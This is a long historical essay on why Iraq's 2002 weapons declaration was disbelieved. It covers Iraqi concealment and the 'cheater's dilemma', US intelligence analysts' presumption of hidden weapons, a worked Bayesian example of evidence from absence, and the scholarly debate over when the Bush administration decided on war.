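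Resolution 1441 was stricter, because it made no exception for honest mistakes. Read literally, it could have counted a shell that a retreating army lost in 1991 as an omission. Iraq had made tens of thousands of chemical munitions and kept poor records of them, so it could hardly have written a declaration that met that standard.

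## Why Iraq could not make a true statement believed

By December 2002 Iraq's central claim was true, but its leaders had little proof and a long record of lying. They had created this problem over eleven years, largely by trying to end UN sanctions without admitting how big their weapons programmes had been. Historians can follow much of their reasoning because Saddam Hussein often recorded his meetings, and American forces captured the tapes and millions of pages of Iraqi files in 2003.

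### How Iraq destroyed its own evidence

In April 1991 the Security Council made the end of sanctions depend on Iraq's disarmament. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most, and senior officials thought they could get through the inspections by declaring some weapons and hiding the rest. Hussein Kamel, the head of military industry, told the scientist preparing the nuclear disclosure, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already" (Pauly 2025, "Sanctions with Inspectors," a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* that draws on the captured records).

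The inspectors were more thorough than Iraq had expected, so Saddam ordered the unilateral destruction of July 1991. Iraq could then keep denying that it had undeclared weapons, and nobody would find anything to contradict it. The CIA later wrote that Iraq wanted to make its false statements "correct in a legalistic sense". But hiding the weapons' existence meant hiding their destruction too, so Iraq kept no proper records and invited no witnesses. Amir al-Sa'adi, Saddam's science adviser, later said this decision had hurt Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

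Officials took elaborate steps to hide the old programmes. At Rashdiya, Iraq's centrifuge laboratory, they stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica without traces of enriched uranium. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge research and organised the concealment, first assumed that Saddam wanted to restart the programme later. By 1993 he thought the deception had more to do with foreign pressure, because inspectors had already removed the machinery Iraq would have needed.

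Iraq did keep many technical papers, which its security services moved between safe houses and, for a time, stored in a railway carriage. When Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, officers spent almost two days burning them and destroyed about a quarter. Then someone suggested blaming Kamel, so they drove the remaining boxes to his chicken farm at night and led the UN to them. This was Iraq's biggest honest disclosure, but Iraq lied about where the papers had been. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

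That month General Amin, whose office dealt with inspectors, listed the secrets that Kamel knew and Iraq had not declared. Pauly says that Iraq then admitted all of them. In a retrospective assessment that Pauly quotes, the CIA concluded that "major concealment operations ended in 1995". Smaller operations continued. After inspectors found the Air Force's record of chemical bombs in 1998, Saddam ordered a committee to remove papers on past programmes from the military factories. Officials also locked away financial documents that they thought too valuable to destroy and too controversial to declare.

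### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) is the best-known account of how Iraq trapped itself. She argued that from 1991 to 2003, Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal when new revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but continued denial also kept them in place.

If Iraq admitted something new, inspectors could account for one more item, but they also had proof that its last "full, final and complete" declaration was false, and they would reasonably ask what else it had left out. If Iraq said nothing, its accounts still had gaps and the inspectors could not end their investigation. Its leaders therefore tended to admit only what they believed the other side already knew, which made every admission look forced. Once Iraq had no weapons left to reveal, it could not easily show that this was why its admissions had stopped.

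Saddam's advisers discussed this problem in May 1995, in a meeting that Pauly describes. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit that Iraq had had a biological weapons programme, because France and Russia could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Kamel preferred to explain the missing biological material without admitting that Iraq had put any of it into weapons. Iraq followed Kamel's approach in July, but his defection forced it to admit to the weapons as well.

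Some of these admissions surprised the UN. The CIA found that they had "strengthened the West's perception of Iraq as a successful and efficient deceiver". UNSCOM opened an investigation into how Iraq had hidden its programmes and asked to visit more military sites and palaces. The inspectors had good reason, since they had just learned how much they had missed. But Iraqi officials saw that their most cooperative step so far had brought more intrusive inspections and no relief from sanctions.

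Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Threats can persuade a government to comply only if it believes complying will end the punishment, and the United States gave Iraq little reason to believe this. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam American policy. Rolf Ekéus, a former head of UNSCOM, later said lifting sanctions had been "politically untenable for the American leadership".

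On a tape from August 1991, Saddam was already complaining that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. In 1998 he told his advisers that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the UN's demands in about three years but might spend another ten on the remaining 5 per cent. He often described Iraq's choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998.

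During the air strikes of December 1998, Saddam drafted a secret resolution cancelling Iraq's acceptance of every Security Council decision since the Gulf War, including the ceasefire terms. Two officials who knew of the three signed copies told the Iraq Survey Group that they knew of no action that followed. Even so, the resolution suggests that Saddam felt free to break the rules when he could, so he was not simply an honest leader whom nobody believed.

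Pauly also concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam let inspectors return in 2002, when he had less reason than ever to trust American promises. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he feared an invasion and hoped the sanctions would end if inspectors found nothing.

### Officials who deceived one another

Braut-Hegghammer argues that the dilemma was harder to resolve because Saddam could not rely on his own officials. Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a leader depends on subordinates who have their own interests and know things the leader does not. By her account, officials also disagreed about what to disclose and what to deny.

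The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had repeatedly made its weapons staff sign pledges to comply with UN restrictions. A former employee of the military industry ministry said he had signed one in 1993, under penalty of death, and others in 1994 or 1995 and in 1999. In 1997 the minister, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, made his staff certify on pain of death that they had no documents about banned weapons, and his scientists handed over rooms full of them. Scientists had signed a similar agreement a year earlier but had evidently kept documents anyway.

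Such threats could also encourage people to keep quiet, because an official who had already broken the rules might be safer hiding the evidence than reporting it. The scientists who dumped anthrax near Saddam's palace decided not to report it for this reason.

Huwaysh said he told his staff to avoid anything that might prevent the lifting of sanctions. His subordinates said he ignored the UN's restrictions and told them no amount of evidence would ever satisfy the UN. His ministry also hid purchases of dual-use goods from Amin's office, which it regarded as an obstacle. Amin's office produced the declaration, so it could have left out things it did not know existed.

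Even Saddam seems to have been unsure what his government was doing. In 2001 he asked Huwaysh, "Do you have any programs going on that I don't know about?" Huwaysh said no and assumed Saddam was testing him. But Huwaysh also thought Saddam's son Qusay could have been running a secret project inside the security services.

### How protecting Saddam looked like hiding weapons

After the Gulf War, Saddam gave the job of hiding weapons to the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected him against coups. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont 2023), drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, explains that UNSCOM therefore had to investigate the people who kept Saddam in power to find out how Iraq had deceived it. Saddam had good reason to resist, because American intelligence had penetrated the inspections and the United States had attempted a coup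 against him.

Iraqis hid from inspectors many things that had nothing to do with banned weapons. According to the Iraq Survey Group, security officers removed papers about Saddam's family, prisoners and human rights abuses. Huwaysh told his managers to hide evidence that Iraq had illegally bought conventional arms from Russia, Belarus and Yugoslavia. In late 1998 Saddam kept inspectors out of a Ba'ath Party headquarters because he thought they could pinpoint his location for American bombers. Iraq withheld the Air Force document partly for fear that Iran would use it to claim compensation for chemical attacks.

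The army also kept moving air defence equipment and other valuable hardware to protect it from cruise missiles, and did so more often after President Bush threatened Iraq in January 2002. Aziz said the committee that prepared for inspections never thought these movements would look suspicious.

Some efforts to comply looked suspicious too. In early 2003 Iraq ordered military units to check that they had no old banned weapons. Colin Powell told the Security Council that intercepted orders to clean a site before an inspection were evidence of a cover-up. Helfont says Iraqi records show that officials were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before.

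The CIA examined these mistakes in *Misreading Intentions*, a review dated 5 January 2006 that the National Security Archive (2012) later obtained. The review criticised analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". They had concentrated on finding weapons and paid too little attention to what a "paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect, such as its security and reputation. The review also said they had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed and whether most of what it was saying by the end of 1995 was true.

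### Did Saddam want Iran to think he had weapons?

Another explanation is that Saddam got rid of his weapons but kept the world guessing so that Iran would not attack. This theory is known as "deterrence by doubt", a phrase an Iraqi general used when Americans interviewed him after the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group largely accepted it and thought Saddam felt he had to bluff, because clear proof that he had disarmed would expose Iraq's weakness to Iran. In a speech in early 2001, Saddam said that Iraq was not trying to build up weapons but would "never hesitate to possess the weapons to defend Iraq".

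The theory became popular after the release of Saddam's conversations with the FBI. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) collects reports of 20 interviews and five informal conversations from February to June 2004, most of them led by George Piro, an Arabic-speaking agent. In June notes quoted by the Mail & Guardian, Piro wrote that Saddam believed Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran". Saddam also said that UN inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage.

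Fox News' *FBI Interviews Saddam Bluffed About WMD Out of Fear of Iran* presented this as an admission that Saddam had let the world believe he had weapons. The notes quoted in the press do not contain that admission. They help explain why he kept inspectors out between 1998 and 2002, but he could have been hiding Iraq's weaknesses without pretending to have weapons.

Helfont rejects the theory. Scholars have found no evidence of such a strategy in the captured records, and Iraq had been telling the world for a decade that it had no banned weapons. The general who coined the phrase later said that Western media reports had influenced him, and that Saddam "never signaled the existence of WMD". In a closed meeting in 1998, Saddam told Iraq's leaders that they might think he still had hidden weapons, but "We have nothing; not even one screw." Pauly also found no new evidence for the theory and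 thinks Iraq feared that admitting its past would bring more punishment.

The lack of documents does not disprove the theory that Saddam was bluffing to deter his enemies. One of his closest associates said Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, so it may never have been written down. Iraq's earlier lies are better evidence against the theory. A weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, yet until July 1995 Iraq denied that it had ever made biological weapons.

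The Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* argues that Saddam bluffed until late 2002, then decided to cooperate so as "not to give President Bush any excuses to start a war". This fits the declaration better than the idea that he was still bluffing when Iraq submitted it, but he might have made the same decision if he had never bluffed. Fear of Iran probably made him more reluctant to admit inspectors, but there is little evidence that he deliberately tried to look armed.

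### What Saddam told his generals, and what he thought Washington knew

Saddam left some of his own officers unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to Huwaysh, Saddam told his generals before December 2002 to concentrate on their jobs because he had "something in his hand". Then, in a series of meetings late that year, he told commanders and officials that Iraq had none, and asked senior colleagues to back him up. Aziz said the news surprised the generals, and morale dropped rapidly.

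Helfont concludes from the archives that Saddam had consistently told his subordinates the truth. This could fit with Aziz's account if Saddam was more open with political leaders than with field commanders. Before those meetings, a general could have sincerely but mistakenly told a foreign spy that Iraq had hidden weapons. In March 2003 Saddam confused people again by asking his ministers to "resist one week and after that I will take over". They thought he had a secret weapon, although he may have been planning an insurgency.

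American threats also made some Iraqis doubt their own government. In the autumn of 2002 Saddam asked his ministers, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" But Huwaysh could not understand why Bush would threaten Iraq so openly without irrefutable information, and began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something.

The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reported that Saddam misjudged American intentions partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he assumed that Washington already knew Iraq had disarmed, he would have seen its questions about old weapons as a pretext and a better declaration as pointless.

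Some of his officials thought this way. In February 2003 Amin told Hans Blix that war was coming and "nothing you or we can do will stop it". After the invasion, captured scientists were surprised when a former inspector tried to settle the old material balances with them, because they had assumed the questions were a ruse. This may be one reason Iraq reused so much old text in its December declaration.

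### What Iraq could have written instead

Readers could learn very little from the denial itself, so Iraq needed to add information that was damaging to admit and that inspectors could check. Iraq had some information of this kind, as the table shows.

| What Iraq could have declared | How inspectors could have used it | Why Iraq might have refused |
|---|---|---|
| The extra anthrax and where its staff dumped it | Sample the site and question the staff | It would prove that the biological declarations were false, and the staff feared Saddam |
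| All 380 imported missile engines | Count them and check the purchase papers | It would admit much more sanctions-breaking than Iraq had declared |
| The intelligence service's laboratories | Visit them and question the scientists | It would expose work on poisons for assassinations |
| Surviving records of the propellant for its Scud missiles | Check Iraq's account of how it had used and destroyed the propellant | They would show that Iraq had made an ingredient itself before 1991 |
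| The financial papers it had locked away | Compare them with the declared imports | Officials thought them too controversial to declare |

A declaration like this would probably have made a better impression on Blix, who kept asking for evidence. It might also have helped France and Russia argue for more inspections. But it would have confirmed that Iraq had lied in earlier declarations, and the United States could have called each admission another breach. Iraq would have needed assurance that honesty would not give Washington a stronger case for war. Pauly quotes the journalist Steve Coll, whose 2024 history of the period describes American diplomacy as "a test designed for Saddam to fail".

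A truthful declaration could not have included the mobile biological plants, because they did not exist. If Iraq had falsely confessed to having them, inspectors would have asked to see them, and when Iraq could not produce them, it would have looked as if it was hiding them.

Iraq had a much better chance of being believed in 1991, when it still had the weapons, the records and the people who had made them. It could have declared everything and destroyed it in front of inspectors. Saddam told the FBI in 2004 that he should have let the United Nations witness the destruction, according to The Spokesman-Review. The United States might still have kept the sanctions in place, but the inspectors would have had their own records of what Iraq had destroyed.

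## How analysts came to require proof of absence

Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed mattered more because analysts had come to treat missing proof as a sign of hidden weapons. The same mistake led to the charges about anthrax, mobile laboratories and aluminium tubes. Analysts started from a reasonable suspicion, stopped testing it, and then read almost any new fact as support for it.

### From hypothesis to presumption

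The Silberman-Robb Commission did not blame American analysts for starting from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons. They had good reason to, because Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programmes and failed to account for old stocks. *Case Study* objects that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts then "shifted the burden of proof" and would change their minds only if they saw evidence that Iraq did not have weapons.

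The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they could have concluded Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme only if a very well-placed and reliable human source had given them specific information. But after 1998 the CIA had no sources of its own in Iraq reporting on weapons programmes, so the agency could not meet the standard its analysts had set.

The Security Council had also put the burden of proof on Iraq, which probably made the analysts' standard seem natural. But the Council's rule concerned Iraq's obligations to the UN, while analysts had to judge what Iraq actually had. A tax office can reject an expense claim for lack of receipts, but the missing receipts do not show that the taxpayer never spent the money. The commission accepted that American policy put the burden on Iraq, but said the intelligence agencies should have used a more objective standard.

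Analysts and intelligence officers also dismissed several human sources who said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that analysts assumed these sources were lying or ignorant, but valued sources who reported weapons. Officers in the field had instructions to find out how much Iraq was making and where it hid its stocks, but not whether it had any banned weapons at all.

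In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Jervis (2010) adds the case of Hussein Kamel, who told interviewers after defecting in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programmes were moribund. The public heard instead that he had described continuing programmes. Jervis, who led a small team that studied the failure for the US government, could not explain who had spread this false version or why analysts paid so little attention to what Kamel had said.

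Analysts also discounted the inspectors' findings. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 named a vaccine institute at Amiriyah as a site for producing biological agents. UN inspectors went there after they returned to Iraq and found no sign of such work. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, analysts blamed the result on the inspectors' inexperience and Iraq's skill at deception.

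The commission found that in twelve years American agencies had produced no papers on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, either to escape sanctions or because he feared being caught. The national intelligence officer for the Near East said it would have been very difficult to publish the idea even as a "red-team" exercise, in which analysts argue against the accepted view.

### Inferences stacked on inferences

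The presumption also hid how little evidence analysts had. Both American inquiries criticised "layering", their term for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. Their main example was the Estimate's claim that Iraq had up to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it added in the previous year.

The claim that Iraq had recently added to its chemical weapons stocks began with satellite images of a type of tanker truck that had accompanied chemical weapons during the Gulf War. Analysts took the truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological activity, and then judged that Iraq had been moving chemical munitions between depots in the spring of 2002. They concluded from the amount of movement that Iraq had made more agent. But the same trucks could have been serving conventional munitions or doing routine work. After the 2003 war, the agency that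 had analysed the images decided that the movement was probably ordinary maintenance and supply.

Some of the apparent increase in activity was a result of greater American satellite coverage. Between 2001 and 2002, the United States more than doubled its coverage of suspected weapons sites and began photographing depots it had not regularly covered before. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so they mistook the additional photographs for evidence of increased activity.

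A long chain of inferences can be weak even if each step looks reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 70 per cent chance that the trucks indicated chemical weapons, a 70 per cent chance that, if they did, Iraq was moving a stockpile, and a 70 per cent chance that, if it was, the stockpile was growing. The chance that all three steps were right would be only 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), about half what a reader who saw only the last step would think.

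Analysts also based judgments about one kind of weapon on judgments about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports of mobile biological plants then pushed them the other way, because they reasoned that a government hiding one programme was probably hiding the other. Jervis defends this kind of reasoning in principle, since several doubtful reports can add up to a good case if each has some chance of being right. But it works only if the reports are not all wrong for the same reason. Part of the analysts' confidence about chemical weapons depended on Curveball's biological weapons reports, which he had made up.

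Readers of the Estimate could not see most of this. It said the agencies had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, but did not explain that the figures came largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts and from its capacity to produce more. Some of its warnings about uncertainty made Iraq look more dangerous, such as the statement that analysts were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts. In Britain, the Butler Review found that readers of intelligence thought "likely" and "probable" meant slightly different things, while its writers used the two words interchangeably.

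### How much a weak declaration could show

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which here are the probability that Iraq has weapons divided by the probability that it has none:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if Iraq has weapons ÷ chance of the evidence if it has none)*

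Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the evidence makes weapons more likely, and if it is below 1, less likely. If it is exactly 1, the evidence doesn't change the probability. The numbers in the example below are illustrative.

Suppose an analyst in early December 2002 is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, so the odds are 9 to 1. Iraq then hands over a thin declaration full of recycled text. Iraq would be 90 per cent likely to do this if it were hiding weapons, and 80 per cent likely if it had none but had lost its records, because it would have little new to report. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so the odds rise to 10.125 to 1 and the analyst's belief rises from 90 to 91 per cent.

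Inspectors now visit 20 suspect sites and find nothing. If Iraq has weapons, each visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding some, so the chance of finding nothing at all 20 sites is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If Iraq has no weapons, the chance of finding nothing is 100 per cent. The odds that Iraq has weapons therefore fall to about 1.23 to 1, a probability of 55 per cent.

A second analyst looks at the same 20 empty sites and says that Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would find nothing even if the weapons existed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and this analyst's belief that the weapons exist stays at 91 per cent.

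| Evidence | Chance if Iraq has weapons | Chance if it has none | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 90% |
| Thin, recycled declaration | 90% | 80% | 91% |
| Then 20 empty sites, counted as evidence | 12% | 100% | 55% |
| Or 20 empty sites, explained by concealment | 100% | 100% | 91% |

The second analyst would still be 91 per cent sure after 2,000 empty sites. This position is also inconsistent if the analyst would have treated a discovery as proof of weapons. If a discovery would raise the belief, finding nothing must lower it at least a little.

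Concealment was a serious possibility, and analysts could allow for it without ignoring the inspections. Suppose there is an even chance that any weapons are hidden too well for inspectors to find. Then the 20 empty sites lower the probability that Iraq has weapons to 85 per cent, and no number of further empty sites could lower it below about 84. Since even that chance of perfect concealment makes inspections nearly worthless as evidence, analysts needed good evidence of concealment. Jervis found that they had treated it as a fact when they should have tested it, and that they could not point to a series of recently exposed deceptions.

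The example also depends on how an innocent Iraq would behave. Many American officials thought that a disarmed government facing invasion would search its files and explain every gap. Someone who agreed might put the chance of an innocent Iraq submitting a thin declaration at only 20 per cent. The likelihood ratio would then be 4.5, and the belief would rise to 98 per cent. The disagreement should therefore have been about what a disarmed Iraq could and would write, but analysts could hardly settle this if they never considered that Iraq might have disarmed.

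Iraq had destroyed many of its records, and its officials feared the consequences of new admissions, so 80 per cent is a better estimate than 20. If honest and dishonest governments are equally likely to fail a test, a failure doesn't help tell them apart. Neither an army that lost 550 mustard shells nor one that hid them would be able to show what had happened to them.

### Jervis's defence of the conclusion

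Jervis agrees that analysts made serious errors, but argues that avoiding them would have made the judgments "less certain" without leading to "a fundamentally different conclusion". Saddam had pursued these weapons for years and had used chemical ones effectively. He had the money, technicians and purchasing networks to start again, and no other obvious reason to obstruct inspectors. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had partly different information and still believed that Iraq had active programmes.

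The truth was also hard to believe. Few readers in 2002 would have accepted that fear of Saddam kept his own scientists from accounting for their anthrax. Jervis also points out that analysts always interpret reports in light of what they already know. If they had intercepted orders to remove all traces of banned weapons from military bases in Canada, they would rightly have drawn a very different conclusion.

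In his view, the analysts' central error was not realising how much they were relying on this background and how little on new reports. They should have told policymakers that the evidence was good enough for a civil case, where a claim usually has to be more likely than not, but too weak for a criminal conviction.

Jervis also accuses the inquiries of hindsight. He thinks it implausible that they would have made the same criticisms if American troops had found the weapons. This is a fair warning against judging a method by one result. But some mistakes, such as using a report from a known fabricator or mistaking more photographs for more activity, would have been mistakes whatever the troops found.

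The commission's position is closer to his than it first appears. It said the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. But it accepted that considering whether Saddam had disarmed would probably not have led analysts to the right answer, though it would at least have warned policymakers that he might have done so.

Jervis thinks analysts could have learned much more from what they did not find. Missing evidence counts against a claim if the claim implies that the evidence should be there. A country building centrifuges needs many parts besides tubes, and analysts had no evidence that Iraq was looking for them. Mobile biological plants should have come with safety measures, and there was no sign of those either. A large effort to question Iraqi scientists had also produced very little, but the Estimate did not discuss this. Donald Rumsfeld, the US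 defence secretary, liked to say that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is sometimes good advice. Western governments missed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme for years, and they also missed Albania's chemical weapons.

His defence works better for October 2002, when the agencies wrote the Estimate, than for March 2003, when inspectors had spent more than three months testing the claims on the ground. The first analyst in the example ends at 55 per cent, which is consistent with Jervis's view that weapons could still seem more likely than not. But a government told the chance was 55 per cent would have understood the threat very differently from one told that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons.

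### Who dissented

Some American agencies disagreed with parts of the Estimate. The Energy Department dissented on the tubes. The State Department's intelligence bureau also rejected the wider nuclear judgment, but only because it thought the evidence was insufficient. Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's small drones were more likely meant for other missions, such as reconnaissance, than for spraying biological agents.

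Two analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center later said they had disagreed about chemical weapons too. The centre put the stockpile at 10 to 100 tonnes and did not think Iraq had restarted production. The analysts accused the official in charge of suppressing this view. The commission rejected the accusation because the centre had several chances to add a dissent and never did.

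These dissenters were closer to the truth than the majority, but none argued that Iraq had disarmed. Jervis adds that some were right mainly because they started from different assumptions. The State Department's analysts doubted the reports about uranium from Niger because they thought Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was "bound to be caught". The vice chairman of the council that produced the Estimate saw no point in consulting outside experts, and told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they would only have been "an amen chorus".

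Analysts had little time to argue. Congress asked for the Estimate on 9 September 2002 and wanted it within three weeks. Agencies normally spent several months on an estimate and might meet several times to settle their differences, but this time they held one long meeting.

### The dispute over political pressure

The 2004 and 2005 inquiries both looked for evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments, and neither found any. The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people. The commission questioned the analysts who had worked on the main judgments, and all of them said they had reached their own conclusions. The CIA official who investigates complaints of politicisation said analysts on Iraq had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but this was pressure to produce a lot of work quickly.

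The commission did find that the expectation of war had affected the atmosphere. Some analysts sensed that managers would not welcome a challenge to the accepted view. But this was not limited to Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the agency's whole analytical branch.

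These findings depend heavily on what analysts said about themselves. Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, argued that no analyst would want to admit that politics had shaped a paper, and that successful politicisation is usually subtle. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) quotes him on analysts' wish to avoid "putting unwelcome assessments on the desks of policymakers". Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA almost a dozen times and repeatedly sent his briefers back for more information. The commission considered tough questioning legitimate, even from officials who disliked the answers, but analysts could learn from the same questions which answers would cause trouble.

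Prados, a historian at the National Security Archive, relies mainly on the history of the CIA's public paper on Iraq's weapons. The CIA released it in October 2002 as an unclassified version of the Estimate. But the White House had asked for a public paper in May, and a draft existed by July, two months before Congress requested the Estimate. Prados compared the draft with the final text and found that all the changes strengthened the case against Iraq. Many of them matched what Pentagon officials had asked for.

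The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the public paper with the declassified parts of the Estimate. The CIA had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings, which turned opinions into statements of fact. It had also left out the names of the dissenting agencies and most of their arguments, and added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland. Other cuts made the public paper less alarming, such as the omission of the claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents.

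The commission's less sinister explanation for the missing caveats was that officials had prepared the two papers separately and dropped phrases such as "we assess" when they tried to make them match. This may be true, but it does not explain the new warning about the homeland. The dates support Prados's argument that the administration wanted a public case against Iraq before anyone had requested a full assessment, but they do not show that analysts would otherwise have reached a different conclusion.

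The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) separately examined how officials had used the intelligence, concentrating on five major speeches by President Bush, Cheney and Colin Powell. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, the committee's chairman, Rockefeller (2008), told the Senate that intelligence supported many of the statements, although that intelligence was flawed. But officials had often sounded more certain than the agencies were and had left out dissenting views. The available intelligence contradicted some claims, including Bush and Cheney's suggestion that Saddam was prepared to give weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States.

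The committee approved the report 10 to 5. Republican opponents objected that the report compared the speeches only with finished intelligence papers, although officials had seen much more, and that it ignored similar statements by Democrats. The committee did not try to explain why officials had overstated the evidence. Its findings are compatible with those of the earlier inquiries, because an official can exaggerate a judgment that analysts reached honestly.

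Jervis tested the charge of politicisation through comparisons. If analysts had simply wanted to please the White House, they should also have given it the link it wanted between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but the CIA refused despite repeated challenges. Two of the dissents on weapons came from parts of the State and Defense departments, even though those departments were closer to policy than the CIA. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift from earlier assessments to the Estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. Jervis replied that new, though mostly wrong, information explained much of the shift. Curveball's reports began in 2000 and the CIA became alarmed about the tubes in spring 2001, both before the pressure became significant.

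He also accepts that the political climate discouraged doubt and made analysts sound too certain. He thinks the best evidence of politicisation is that American and British agencies did not reassess their judgments when inspectors returned to Iraq and kept finding nothing. He suspects that analysts stopped looking closely at the evidence once they saw that their governments were committed to overthrowing Saddam. If he is right, political pressure distorted their judgment most in the months when new evidence should have changed their minds.

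## What the wrong judgment cost, and how far it caused the war

Historians disagree about whether the Bush administration had settled on war before December 2002, partly because they can see only a fraction of the American records. If it had, its mistaken judgment of the declaration changed little, because American troops would have invaded anyway. If it was still undecided, the judgment may have helped start a war that killed at least 150,000 Iraqis.

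### When Bush decided

There is good evidence that Bush decided on war early. On 28 December 2001, General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, showed Bush a concept for an invasion, according to the National Security Archive. Pfiffner's *The Decision to Go to War with Iraq* quotes Bush as telling Condoleezza Rice in March 2002, "We're taking him out." Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, recalled that when he raised doubts about a war, Rice told him not to waste his breath because the president had decided. Haass dated the decision to the summer of 2002. Congress authorised force that October, two months before Iraq handed over the declaration.

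*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) reviews twenty years of scholarship and divides it into two schools. The "hegemony school" holds that the United States invaded mainly to preserve and extend its power, and that Iraq's weapons were a pretext. One of its members, Ahsan Butt, argues that Iraq could have done nothing to avoid war, because Washington wanted to crush a rival to restore its reputation for strength after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this view, the demand for a declaration was a way to win allies and public support. George Tenet, the CIA director, wrote in his memoir that he doubted weapons were the principal cause of the war.

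The "security school" holds that fear of another attack drove the decision. Its leading member, the historian Melvyn Leffler, interviewed many of Bush's officials for a book published in 2023. He argues that Bush was undecided until January 2003 and that his "coercive diplomacy", negotiation backed by the threat of force, was a real attempt to disarm Iraq without a war. In *Book Review*, Duelfer, the former head of the Iraq Survey Group, called the book "a great correction" to the popular account.

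Costigliola, Casler and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-6*, were less convinced. Several thought Leffler had trusted people who had reputations to repair, although he had checked their accounts against documents. James Lebovic asked why the Americans gave such low priority to seizing the weapons after the invasion if the weapons were their main worry. Bad planning could also explain the low priority, and Leffler describes a badly managed administration.

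Leffler replied that Bush and Tony Blair had agreed in the summer of 2002 that war would be unnecessary if Saddam Hussein disclosed and gave up his weapons. This supports the view that Bush was open to a peaceful outcome, but Iraq could not meet the condition because it had no weapons to give up. Bush's advisers did not doubt that it had some.

Stieb suggests a middle position, in which Bush's officials were so pessimistic about Iraq that choosing coercive diplomacy amounted to a decision for war, though not quite a final one. This best fits how they handled the declaration. Rice expected the declaration to be a sham before she could have read it. The notes to Chapter 11 of Douglas Feith's memoir, *War and Decision*, cite a Pentagon paper on dealing with the declaration dated 2 December, five days before Iraq delivered it. The paper alone proves little, since any government would have prepared.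 But by 18 December Bush was calling the declaration a test of whether Saddam would take his final opportunity, and treating the test as failed. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the United States gave up on Iraqi compliance "before the inspectors had properly begun their task".

Some American officials still expected another step. According to the Iraq Inquiry, one told a British diplomat on 12 December that the administration would probably decide in mid-January to offer Iraq "one last chance". So the judgment that the declaration was false probably reinforced a decision the administration had nearly made.

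### Attacking a suspect without clear evidence

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro explain the war without assuming that anyone was foolish or dishonest. In their theory, a strong state suspects that a weaker one is secretly building nuclear weapons, and must decide whether to attack without knowing if the suspicion is true.

If the strong state were certain to attack, the weak one would gain nothing by building weapons. But if the weak state never built them, the strong one would have no reason to attack, and if the strong state never attacked, the weak one would build. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in the model each side takes the risk only some of the time, and some attacks hit a state that is not building weapons. Debs and Monteiro call these "mistaken" preventive wars and think the Iraq War was one.

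According to one explanation of the Iraq War, war becomes more likely when the strong state has worse information, and when the weapons it fears would shift the balance of power more relative to the cost of attacking. This would explain why the United States attacked Iraq but not North Korea, which had a real nuclear programme. North Korea could do terrible damage with conventional weapons, while the Gulf War suggested that Iraq would be easy to defeat. After 11 September, American leaders also trusted their intelligence agencies less to spot a danger in time.

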